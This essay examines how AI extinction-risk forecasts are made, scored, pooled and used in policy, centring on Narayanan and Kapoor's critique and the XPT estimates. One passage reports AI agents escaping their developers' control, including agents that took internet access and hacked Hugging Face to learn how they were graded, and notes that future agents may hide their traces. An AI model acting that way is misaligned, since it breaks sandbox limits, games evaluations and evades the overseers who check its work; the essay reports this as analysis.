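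Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin farming worldwide. AI researchers have nothing similar. Cotra and others studied brains to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need, but even a perfect estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

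A better theory would still leave some guesswork. Suppose a model's estimate of a risk is one in a million, but a forecaster thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong and the risk is really 1 percent. The overall risk is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the model's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the forecaster's two guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that anyone who allows for model error this way is guessing. Asteroid forecasts that allow for it also involve guessing, but observations leave much less room for an asteroid model to be badly wrong.

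*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the more basic difficulty that nobody can list all the events that need probabilities. This is a serious problem for anyone who adds up the probabilities of scenarios, because the total leaves out any scenario nobody has thought of. But a forecaster can estimate the chance of an outcome without listing every way it could happen. The XPT's question about whether AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive is clear enough without such a list.

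Some researchers do show how they reach a number. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen 2026) classifies the ways humanity might survive AI and uses them to roughly estimate the chance that it won't. Readers can dispute an estimate like this one step at a time, but each step is still a judgment, and the way a forecaster divides up the problem can change the answer even when every input looks reasonable. For example, a forecaster who lists six things that must all go wrong, each with a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, gets a 1.6 percent chance of catastrophe, while one who lists six safeguards that must all hold, each with a 90 percent chance, gets 47 percent.

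### Does skill at other forecasts carry over?

A forecaster with no past cases and no theory can only ask people to rely on the forecaster's own track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who has often predicted elections correctly and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. We would not believe this forecast, because the record concerns a very different kind of event. They think human extinction from AI is also too different from anything forecasters have been scored on.

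The alien example is extreme. Tetlock's study of political experts suggests that forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another to some extent, but not that it extends to forecasting human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects. These events are neither unique nor rare, so a forecaster's good record on some milestones is evidence of skill at predicting others. These forecasts also need less justification because governments use them for less drastic decisions, such as preparing for job losses.

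Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint about milestone forecasts is that the definitions are often too weak. In 2024, more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters gave a combined 96 percent chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. But they thought an AI system could pass those exams without being able to replace many workers, so the forecast was of little use for policy. They would prefer direct forecasts of changes in the labour market or in military spending on AI, although such questions are harder to define.

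They did not apply their argument about skill consistently. They wrote that anyone who gives weight to the XPT's risk estimates should give it to the superforecasters' estimates, because earlier research had found that trained forecasters did better than domain experts. But that research covered the kinds of questions they had just called irrelevant to AI extinction. Later results don't support the preference either. The two groups were about equally accurate on the XPT's resolved questions, and AI progress surprised the domain experts less. The resolved AI questions did not concern catastrophe, so accuracy is not a good reason to prefer either group's risk estimate.

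### The forecaster who never goes below 1 percent

A tail risk is a very unlikely outcome that would do very great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary scoring can't expose a forecaster who exaggerates such risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. In both sets, the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, and the forecasters know them. F always states the true probability. G does the same, except that G says 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower than that.

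F is very slightly better than G. The two are equally good on the 99 percent of questions where the true probability is at least 1 percent. On the rest, G's expected Brier score is worse by (*ε* − *p*)², where *p* is the true probability and *ε* is G's minimum. Averaged over all the questions, the difference is *ε*³/3, or about 0.0000003. For the logarithmic score, the average difference is about *ε*²/4, or 0.000025.

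Luck affects the scores far more than F's small advantage does. The score on a single question typically varies by about 0.2 on the Brier scale and 0.5 on the logarithmic one, and the average over *N* questions varies by those amounts divided by √*N*. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that F and G would each need to answer on the order of a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, for F to have a 95 percent chance of outscoring G. A fuller calculation gives about two billion for the logarithmic score and two trillion for the Brier score.

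The numbers are so large mainly because of how the thought experiment is set up. F and G answer different questions, so one of them may get more favorable questions by chance, and only 1 percent of the questions can reveal any difference between them. The table shows roughly how many questions each forecaster would need to answer under other conditions.

| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
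|---|---|---|
| Different questions, all probabilities | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Different questions, only events below 1% | 100,000 | 24 million |
| Same questions, all probabilities | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Same questions, only events below 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A forecaster who exaggerates badly is even easier to expose. Suppose G gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. If G's forecasts were right, the chance that none happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Someone who had thought 1 percent and one in a million equally plausible should now be about 95 percent sure of the lower figure. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call this kind of exaggeration "simply empirically undetectable".

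But this test doesn't solve the reference-class problem. The 300 events would have to be ones such as dam failures and coups, because human extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to score the forecast. A forecaster might exaggerate the risk of dam failures and still be right about AI. Using 300 unlikely events involving AI would make the test more relevant, but many of them would depend on the same trends, so they would not be independent. The test could still reveal a general habit of exaggerating risks. In the XPT, people who gave high estimates for one danger tended to give high estimates for others, so this habit may affect estimates of AI risk too.

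Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates. If one forecaster gives an event a 1 percent chance and another gives it one in a million, the second forecaster's penalty is larger by 9.2 when the event happens. When it doesn't, the first forecaster's penalty is larger by only about 0.01. The second forecaster would therefore need about 900 such questions on which the event doesn't happen to make up for one on which it does. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an unsure forecaster will choose a number near the top of the plausible range.

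This is not necessarily a mistake, though. A forecaster might think a risk is equally likely to be one in a million, one in 10,000 or one in 100. Both scoring rules reward stating the average, 0.34 percent. This is 34 times the middle value, but it is the right probability for calculating expected harm. The average is easy to misread because almost all of it comes from the one-in-100 possibility.

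### Probabilities for events that happen once

Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability. They largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander, who defends the practice in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Alexander argues that percentages are a clearer way to make a distinction people already make when they call some events "unlikely" and others "very unlikely".

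Alexander also explains how one number can be better than another. Suppose Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a good record, gives a 17 percent chance that a president will be impeached. Given that record, events it gives a 17 percent chance should happen about 17 percent of the time. Over many such questions, oil traders who relied on its numbers would make better decisions than traders who always added five percentage points to them. Alexander gives a 20 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity before 2100, but nobody can show in the same way that 20 percent is better than 2 percent. His argument shows that such a number has a clear meaning, but it doesn't show that the number is accurate.

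Alexander adds that a probability doesn't have to indicate how much the forecaster knows. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and so does a coin you know is biased if you don't know which way. But the difference can matter to someone making a decision, since a few test flips before betting would help only with the biased coin. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on this point by Friedman and Zeckhauser, who argue that identical risk estimates can justify different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI risk estimates lack both a sound basis in evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion.

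Alexander's claim about complete ignorance is harder to defend. He writes that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 percent, and that people give lower numbers because they do know something, such as that most technologies have not destroyed it. But the 50 percent assumes that the future is divided into two possibilities. Someone equally ignorant who divided it into destruction, lasting oppression and neither would give destruction only 33 percent. The starting point therefore depends on how the forecaster divides the possibilities, and forecasters have less evidence to correct it for AI than for elections.

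Stated probabilities can also reveal contradictions. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. To be consistent, the sceptic can give such an attack at most a one-in-a-thousand chance. A worried forecaster puts the risk at 10 percent, gives the attack an 80 percent chance, and would raise the estimate only to 10.2 percent if it happened. If it did not happen, this forecaster should lower the estimate to 9.2 percent. The two disagree sharply about the chance of an event that people could soon observe, but they might never notice if one had called the risk "negligible" and the other "serious".

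Defenders of such forecasts also value them for showing how opinion changes. In mid-December 2021, the combined Metaculus forecast gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. It rose to 45 percent in late January and 70 percent on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. But this example supports the defenders only because the forecasters turned out to be right. If the combined estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI rises from 1 to 3 percent, the forecasters may have learned something or may only have become more anxious, and no event in the following weeks will show which.

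### Why the estimates vary so much

titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, begins with the fact that every such estimate is partly made up. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania is also making up a number, but knows that it must be more than 10,000 and less than a few billion. The probability of extinction has no such lower limit, so a forecaster can be wrong by a factor of a million without saying anything obviously absurd.

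Even good data may not narrow the range of plausible probabilities much. Researchers recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found a clear mathematical pattern in how often attacks of different sizes occur. titotal extended the pattern to an attack that kills everyone and got a chance of three in a billion over the next 50 years. But the data cover only about three powers of ten in the number of deaths, and the extrapolation covers another seven. The exponent, which describes how quickly attacks become rarer as they get deadlier, had also varied between 1.5 and 3 over time. Across seven powers of ten, that difference changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

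The wording of a question also affects the estimates people give. In the Forecasting Research Institute's public survey, the median estimate for extinction caused by AI was about 600,000 times lower when people answered in odds, after seeing examples of very unlikely events, than when they answered in percentages.

People can also make large errors by trying to be modest. titotal imagines Ed, who knows little about volcanoes, estimating the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be overconfident to be 99 percent sure that it won't, so he says 5 percent. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so his estimate is about 700 times too high. Volcanologists can correct Ed with geological evidence, but nobody has comparable evidence for AI. A sceptic who accuses AI experts of making Ed's mistake still has to explain why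 the risk is low.

Forecasters who break a problem into steps can err in the opposite direction. In 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed that Trump had to survive six stages with a 50 percent chance at each, which comes to one in 64. Trump won, and titotal thinks the most likely mistake was treating the stages as independent, because a candidate strong enough to survive one stage is more likely to survive the next. An estimate of AI risk with six steps has the same weakness. If each step is off by a factor of two, the result is typically off by a factor of five or six when the errors are independent, because they partly cancel, but by a factor of 64 when they all go in the same direction.

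The opposite problem is false agreement. If a well-known thinker gives a new danger a 5 percent chance, others may start from that number, and it can soon look like a consensus. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar if the Forecasting Research Institute repeats the XPT. Participants who win money for predicting one another's answers could now copy the published medians, so their estimates could converge without new evidence.

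titotal concludes that the estimates confuse people more than they help. This seems right for a single number without an explanation. But the objections apply with less force to an estimate that someone has divided into steps, because readers can see which step is a guess and whether two steps depend on each other.

### Who has to justify what?

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to some uses of these numbers even if forecasters agreed on them. In their view, a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download has to give the people harmed by the ban a reason beyond a forecaster's estimate that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent.

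This objection doesn't apply to private decisions. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction from AI by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Nobody can measure a change that small, and if the real effect were a thousandth of it, the expected number of lives saved would be about 8,000. Gowers uses the calculation to argue that some mathematicians should work on AI safety. Their choice to do so would restrict nobody else, and saving 8,000 lives in expectation might still justify it.

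A government would also need to know how much a policy reduces the risk, which an estimate of the total risk doesn't show. One commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasts AI with climate change, where modellers can estimate what would happen if nobody tried to cut emissions. AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. This makes it hard to define the risk with no safety effort, and two forecasters may give different numbers because they assume different amounts of effort.

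Another commenter argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low, or that restricting AI would be a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly answered this in a footnote. They acknowledged that forecasters might underestimate the risk, but declined to discuss why, because people use high estimates to justify restrictions. In their view, the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict others' freedom.

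That is a reasonable rule for deciding who has to argue, but it is not evidence about the danger. A court that acquits someone for lack of proof has not shown that the person is innocent. Courts require strong proof, even though some guilty people will go free, because convicting the innocent seems worse. Someone who thinks extinction would be far worse than an unnecessary restriction has reason to want a different standard for AI.

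The appeal to reasonable people can also support restricting AI companies. A company that builds dangerous AI exposes everyone to the danger, including people who never agreed to it. Those people could reasonably reject a policy that allows this, especially when a senior employee of one such company puts the chance of extinction above 10 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle seems to favour the companies only if a ban counts as interference and exposure to the risk does not.

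They also made claims that may be right but that, by their own standard, they need to justify. In the 2024 essay, they state that restrictions on AI development "are likely to increase x-risk", although they say nobody can estimate that risk. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a 15 percent estimate as techno-optimistic, they replied that it was about a thousand times too high for that label. This puts their own threshold at about 0.015 percent.

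A more modest version of their principle survives these objections. The more a policy restricts people, and the less its supporters can explain the danger, the harder the policy is to justify. Even without a reliable probability, supporters can justify a restriction with a tested mechanism or an observed failure.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor tried to describe the uncertainty more precisely by calling a risk speculative if it might be zero and further research could show whether it is. Early that year, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or not, and more measurements settled the question. A 10 percent chance of nuclear war is different, because it mostly depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. Narayanan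 and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment, in which a powerful AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, is more like the asteroid. They also wrote that limiting the number of actors with powerful AI "might make catastrophic risks worse", a more cautious claim than the one in their 2024 essay.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's team, the AI Futures Project, disputes in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that speculative risks can be treated as a separate category and given less priority. Calling a risk speculative does little to change its size. If there is a 50 percent chance that the danger is real, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent for now, whatever its type. The distinction can, however, show whether waiting would help. Astronomers had seven years before the asteroid YR4 might arrive and knew that more observations would settle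 its path, but AI researchers don't know whether they will get an answer before companies build the systems in question.

By May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were treating the burden of proof as a matter of degree. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call a government measure more extraordinary if it responds to harm that has not happened yet, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. They accept that precaution is sometimes warranted and consider US export controls on chips a modest step. Their case against stricter limits is now mostly practical. They expect rivals to match the most advanced models within months, so a ban would gain little time and have to become steadily harsher to keep working.

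That September, after AI agents had escaped their developers' control in several incidents, Kapoor and Narayanan revised some of their views. In the best-known incident, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a test gained access to the internet and hacked the company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admit that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

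These errors concern two assumptions behind their low level of worry, and events tested both within about a year and a half, without anyone needing a probability of extinction. But the incidents also fit their prediction that AI systems would misbehave in public view long before they could do serious harm. The agents hid their traces badly, and the public reacted fiercely. More capable agents may hide their traces better, in which case a fall in reported incidents could mean either that companies had improved their controls or that they had stopped noticing failures.

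## How can a decision-maker weigh method and record together?

A decision-maker can use track records to decide how much weight to give each forecaster, and published methods to work out which parts of a forecast those records have tested. The two main groups in the XPT are a good example because they answered the same questions about AI but gave very different estimates of the danger.

For each of the four AI tests that had resolved by mid-2025, domain experts had given the actual result two to four times as much probability as superforecasters had, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's figures. Someone who initially trusted both groups equally and treated the results as independent would multiply the four ratios and favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But if all four results came from the same leap in language models, they count as only one, and the typical ratio for one result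 is about 3 to 1. The right figure is probably in between. With a correlation of 0.5, for example, the four results would be worth about 1.6 independent tests, which gives odds of about 5 to 1.

How much a decision-maker trusted each group at the start also matters. Superforecasters had years of good results on other subjects before the XPT. A decision-maker who initially favoured them 3 to 1 for that reason would trust the two groups equally after one result that the other group had rated three times as likely as the superforecasters had.

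According to RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, there is no empirical basis for weighting forecasting skill against knowledge of AI in predictions of AGI. The four results provide a little evidence for such a weighting, but only in forecasts of how fast AI's abilities improve.

### Weighting only what the record has tested

The median AI expert in the XPT put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The average of the two is 1.7 percent with equal weights, 2.3 percent if the experts get three times the weight, and 3.0 percent if they get 65 times the weight.

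Even if the four results were independent, 65 to 1 would be the wrong weight here. Predicting that AI would win a gold medal in mathematics required a good sense of how fast AI was improving. A forecaster estimating the risk of extinction also has to judge whether people could control much more capable systems and whether anyone would survive if they couldn't, and no resolved question has tested those judgments.

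The organisers' follow-up questions allow a rough separation between the chance that AGI arrives and the danger once it exists. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.225 percent overall and at 1 percent if AGI arrived by 2070. Domain experts gave 2 percent and 6 percent. If nearly all the risk depends on AGI arriving by then, dividing each group's first figure by its second implies a chance of arrival of about 22.5 percent for superforecasters and 33 percent for experts. A decision-maker can weight those two results by each group's record on AI progress, while weighting the groups equally on the danger once AGI exists, which averages 3.5 percent. The overall risk is then 0.98 percent if both groups get equal weight on AI progress, 1.07 percent if experts get 3 times the weight of superforecasters, and 1.16 percent if they get 65 times the weight.

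Dividing medians like this is crude, but it shows the rough size of the effect. Favouring the experts 65 to 1 raises the estimate by about a fifth if the weight applies only to AI progress, and by more than three-quarters if it applies to the whole estimate. A decision-maker can weight AI progress separately only because the forecasters broke their estimates into parts.

### Average the forecasts or multiply them?

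Statisticians call combining several probabilities into one "pooling". The simplest rule is the weighted average. Another common rule is the geometric mean of the odds, which for two small probabilities is close to the square root of their product. For 3 percent and 0.38 percent, it gives 1.1 percent. Switching from the equal-weight average to the geometric mean lowers the estimate by about as much as giving the experts triple weight raises it.

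*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) argues that the right pooling rule depends on what the numbers mean and how the forecasters' evidence is related. The table applies several rules to the XPT estimates.

| What the decision-maker assumes | Rule | Combined risk |
|---|---|---|
| One group is right, and either is equally likely to be | Average | 1.7% |
| One group is right, and it is three times as likely to be the experts | Weighted average | 2.3% |
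| Both groups interpret the same evidence, but differently | Geometric mean | 1.1% |
| The groups have independent evidence and both started from 50% | Multiply the odds | 0.012% |
| The groups have independent evidence and both started from 0.1% | Multiply the odds, allowing for the starting point | 10.5% |

If both groups once put the risk at 0.1 percent, the superforecasters' evidence multiplied the odds by about 3.8 and the experts' by about 31. Someone with both sets of evidence should multiply the odds by about 118, which raises the risk from 0.1 percent to 10.5 percent, higher than either group's estimate. If both groups had instead started from 50 percent, each would have found strong evidence of safety, and the two sets together would be more reassuring than either alone. XPT participants spent months sharing evidence, so neither case describes them well.

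The rules also treat extreme forecasts differently. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that very low probabilities strongly affect the geometric mean but not the average. If nine forecasters say 3 percent and a tenth says one in a billion, the average is 2.7 percent but the geometric mean is only 0.5 percent. If nine say 0.1 percent and a tenth says 50 percent, the average is 5.1 percent and the geometric mean is 0.2 percent. One person can therefore have a large effect under either rule.

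Pooling rules also have track records. Researchers have improved scores in forecasting tournaments by moving the combined forecast further from 50 percent. One way is to raise the pooled odds to a power such as 1.5, which would cut the geometric mean of the XPT estimates from 1.1 percent to 0.11 percent. But nobody has tested the adjustment on questions about extinction, so its record has the same limits as the superforecasters' record.

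A decision-maker who doesn't know which group to believe should probably average the two groups' forecasts. If each group is equally likely to be right, the expected harm is halfway between their predictions.

### When the disagreement changes the decision

Different rules for pooling forecasts can lead to the same choice. Tammet and colleagues use forecasts of 30 and 80 percent as an example. Averaging them gives 55 percent and multiplying their odds gives 63 percent, so someone who acts on anything above 50 percent would act either way.

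Suppose a measure costs *C* and cuts the probability *p* of a loss *L* by a fraction *r*. It prevents an expected loss of *prL*, so it is worth taking if *p* is above *C*/(*rL*). If an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and the measure cuts its probability by a tenth, *rL* is $1 trillion, and the measure is worth taking if *p* is above *C* divided by $1 trillion.

| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | Superforecasters (0.38%) | Geometric mean (1.1%) | Average (1.7%) | Experts (3%) |
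|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | take it | take it | take it | take it |
| $10 billion | 1% | reject it | take it | take it | take it |
| $20 billion | 2% | reject it | reject it | reject it | take it |
| $50 billion | 5% | reject it | reject it | reject it | reject it |

The dispute between the groups matters only for measures that cost between $3.8 billion and $30 billion. A minister who is considering a $1 billion programme to test AI systems, and who accepts the other assumptions, does not need to decide which group is right.

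Those other assumptions deserve as much attention as the probability. A loss of $10 trillion is less than a tenth of the world's yearly output, which is far too low for extinction, and a higher figure would justify spending more. The fraction *r* could easily be too high. If the $1 billion programme cut the risk by only 1 percent instead of 10, it would be worth its cost only if the probability were above 1 percent, and superforecasters' estimates would be too low to justify it. Neither group's record helps us estimate *r*. RAND therefore recommends asking forecasters how their estimates would change under different policies.

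When the disagreement matters, it may be worth paying to resolve it. Suppose the two groups are equally likely to be right about the danger. The $10 billion measure produces a net gain of $20 billion if the experts are right and a net loss of $6.2 billion if the superforecasters are right, for an average gain of $6.9 billion. A decision-maker who knew beforehand which group was right would go ahead only if it was the experts, for an average gain of $10 billion. That knowledge is therefore worth up to $3.1 billion, less the cost of any delay. For the $1 billion measure it is worth nothing, because the decision-maker would go ahead in either case.

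### Separating evidence from ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes giving policymakers more than a single probability. Lohn imagines a six-sided die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three sides nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, or 17 percent, which Lohn calls the Belief. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the chance could be as high as four in six, or 67 percent, which Lohn calls the Plausibility. Someone who had to give one probability might say 33 percent, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

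An analyst can describe an AI risk the same way, by dividing 100 percent into certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Belief is the first part, and Plausibility is the first part plus ignorance.

Suppose an analyst applies this to the XPT and interprets the experts' 3 percent as 3 percent certainty of extinction and 97 percent certainty of survival, but thinks their judgment is only 30 percent reliable. The analyst multiplies both figures by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance, which gives 0.9 percent for extinction, 29.1 percent for survival and 70 percent for ignorance. The same steps give about 0.1, 29.9 and 70 percent for the superforecasters. The analyst then multiplies each part of one group's assessment by each part of the other's and adds up the results.

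| Combination | Share |
|---|---|
| Both groups point to extinction, or one does and the other is ignorant | 0.7% |
| Both groups point to survival, or one does and the other is ignorant | 50.0% |
| Both are ignorant | 49.0% |
| The groups contradict each other | 0.3% |

Under Yager's rule, one of the methods Lohn describes, the analyst counts contradictions as ignorance, which gives extinction a Belief of 0.7 percent and a Plausibility of about 50 percent. But the Plausibility comes almost entirely from the analyst's guess about the groups' reliability. If the groups were 60 percent reliable, Belief would be 0.8 percent and Plausibility 18 percent. The calculation also treats the groups' assessments as independent, which they weren't.

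The choice of method can matter even more. Lohn combines two imaginary experts, one 15 percent certain of a catastrophe and the other 20 percent. If they treat the remaining 85 and 80 percent as ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 percent and the Plausibility is 100 percent. If they instead assign the remainder to there being no catastrophe, Yager's rule gives a Belief of 3 percent and a Plausibility of 32 percent. Dempster's rule, which spreads the contradictions across the other categories in proportion to their size, gives 4.2 percent for both Belief and Plausibility. Lohn acknowledges that such varied answers are an important shortcoming.

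The approach is more useful for finding out what people disagree about. In the Institute's 2023 project, the sceptics started at about 0.1 percent and the concerned group at 25 percent. Lohn shows that both could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05 percent, if the sceptics had strong evidence of safety and the concerned group had almost no evidence either way. In that case, they would need to discuss the evidence for safety rather than the evidence for danger. Policymakers can't tell from the stated probabilities whether this was so, but they can also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong it is that it won't.

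Belief and Plausibility can't replace probabilities. As Lohn concedes, they still put numbers on something that may be unknowable, and analysts have had less practice with them. A Brier score also requires a probability, so a forecaster who gives only Belief and Plausibility can't be scored that way.

### Choosing an option that does well under both views

Planners who can't agree on probabilities can use robust decision-making, which looks for an option that performs reasonably well under many plausible forecasts. The table compares three options for the $10 trillion catastrophe. The middle columns show each option's cost plus the remaining expected loss. Regret is how much an option's total exceeds the lowest total achievable under the same forecast.

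| Option | Total if the risk is 0.38% | Total if the risk is 3% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $38 billion | $300 billion | $35 billion |
| Spend $10 billion to cut the risk by 10% | $44.2 billion | $280 billion | $15 billion |
| Spend $40 billion to cut the risk by 25% | $68.5 billion | $265 billion | $30.5 billion |

A planner who cares only about the worst case would spend $40 billion. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods for climate economics, describes this approach as often too conservative. A planner who minimises the largest regret would instead spend $10 billion. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the regret rule to climate policy, where economists don't agree on how likely each model is to be right.

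If the planner takes a weighted average of the two forecasts, the $10 billion option has the lower expected total until the experts' weight passes 62 percent. Equal weights therefore favour spending $10 billion, while weights of 3 to 1 in the experts' favour support spending $40 billion. Applying the experts' record on AI progress to the whole risk estimate would quadruple the budget in this example.

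The regret rule doesn't require weights, but someone still has to choose which forecasts to include. Adding a forecaster who puts the risk at 20 percent would raise the $10 billion option's largest regret to $270 billion and make the $40 billion option the best choice under the rule.

Some measures are useful under almost any forecast. RAND's examples include hiring people with technical expertise, testing AI systems and tracking their abilities. Others, such as strict near-term safety requirements, make more sense if powerful AI will arrive soon. RAND also warns against assuming that preparing too much does little harm, because nobody can count the research that regulation prevented, and fear of catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending.

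### Act now or wait?

Governments also have to decide whether to wait for better evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018) argue in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that confidence in an estimate has three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions vary, and how much new information is likely to change the estimate. All three affected how 223 national security professionals judged imaginary decisions, such as a hostage rescue, in an experiment the two ran.

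Two decisions show why the third part matters. In 2007 US analysts were virtually certain that a reactor in Syria was a military facility, but they couldn't find the other parts of a weapons programme. The reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material, so President Bush had time to learn more and chose not to attack. Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95 percent, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60 percent. President Obama first asked for more information, but by spring 2011 officials had run out of ways to get it, and bin Laden might have left. Obama ordered the raid although the evidence was weaker than in the Syrian case.

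News about AI capabilities arrives every few months, so waiting for it can be sensible. Waiting for forecasters to agree about extinction makes less sense. In the 2023 project, learning the answer to even one of the best questions that would resolve by 2030 was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two sides.

A government can also commit in advance to act when a particular event occurs. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends agreeing on such "signposts" and revisiting plans when they occur. RAND suggests reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or when it automates more than half of AI research.

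Such triggers have to leave enough time to respond. Suppose a government needs two years to prepare for AI that can do month-long projects, or about 167 hours of work, with 80 percent success. If this time horizon doubles every four months, it will grow 64-fold in two years, so preparation would have to start when it reaches 2.6 hours. METR had already measured a horizon of 3.1 hours by May 2026. If the horizon doubles every seven months, preparation can start at about 15.5 hours. A trigger set at two-week projects would leave only four to seven months, because month-long projects are about one doubling away.

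### How governments use forecasts now

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote to inform governments, combines trends, forecasts and scenarios. It includes forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, such as the 2025 pilot study's estimates of a sharp acceleration in AI progress. It also notes that the superforecasters' estimate rises almost to the experts' if AI outperforms people on month-long research projects. Policymakers can therefore see which event would bring the two groups' estimates close together, without having to choose between the groups.

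Some of these forecasts quickly became outdated. The safety report, published in February, used LEAP's median forecast for FrontierMath in 2030, which AI had passed by September. It also extended METR's trend to predict that AI would handle tasks lasting several hours by 2027. METR measured a horizon of just over three hours in May 2026. Governments that rely on a yearly report need a way to update its numbers between editions.

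The report also presents four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. By 2030, AI could be anything from an unreliable helper to a match for people at most or all mental work. The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible. Governments can use them to look for gaps in their plans, but without probabilities, they can't compare a policy that helps only if progress accelerates with one that helps only if it stalls. No one will be able to score the scenarios in 2030 either, because almost any outcome will fit one of them.

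Governments have ways to report probability and confidence separately. US intelligence agencies tell analysts to state how likely an event is and how confident they are, although Friedman and Zeckhauser find the official definitions of confidence vague. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change asks its authors to rate the quality of the evidence and the level of agreement. If an AI forecast included both ratings, readers could at least tell whether a 2 percent estimate came from a tested model or from averaging the estimates of people who strongly disagree.

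### Building a record and a method together

AI forecasters can strengthen both their method and their track record by registering forecasts in advance. A useful entry gives the date, the probability, the exact criteria for deciding the outcome and any assumptions about government policy. It should also name who will measure the result and which AI system they will test. RAND describes two cases that show why these last two details matter. The mathematicians who wrote problems for the FrontierMath benchmark learned only when OpenAI announced its o3 results that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking, and that version differed substantially from the one Meta released.

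Forecasters who publish models should keep a frozen copy of each version, with its code, inputs and default settings. They can then score the old version on new events and publish the result beside the new version's forecast. Otherwise, each update replaces the model before it has built a record, as happened with IHME's COVID-19 model. Outsiders can also use the frozen copy to check whether a revision improved the forecasts or merely fitted them to the latest news. RAND recommends that independent groups test influential models and their main assumptions in this way, and that these groups not depend on the AI companies whose future they are predicting.

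Every registered forecast also needs a simple baseline, such as "no change" or the current trend continued. Forecasters should calculate the baseline on the day they register the forecast, because a flattering one is easy to choose once the answer is known.

Near-term questions are most useful when people with different long-term views expect different answers. Suppose one view gives an event a 40 percent chance and another gives it 10 percent. If the event happens, the odds shift 4 to 1 towards the first view, and if it doesn't, they shift 1.5 to 1 towards the second. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 would typically take about ten independent questions like this if the first view is right, and about 13 if the second is. Testing views about danger requires questions on matters such as whether AI systems resist being shut down, not just on benchmark scores.

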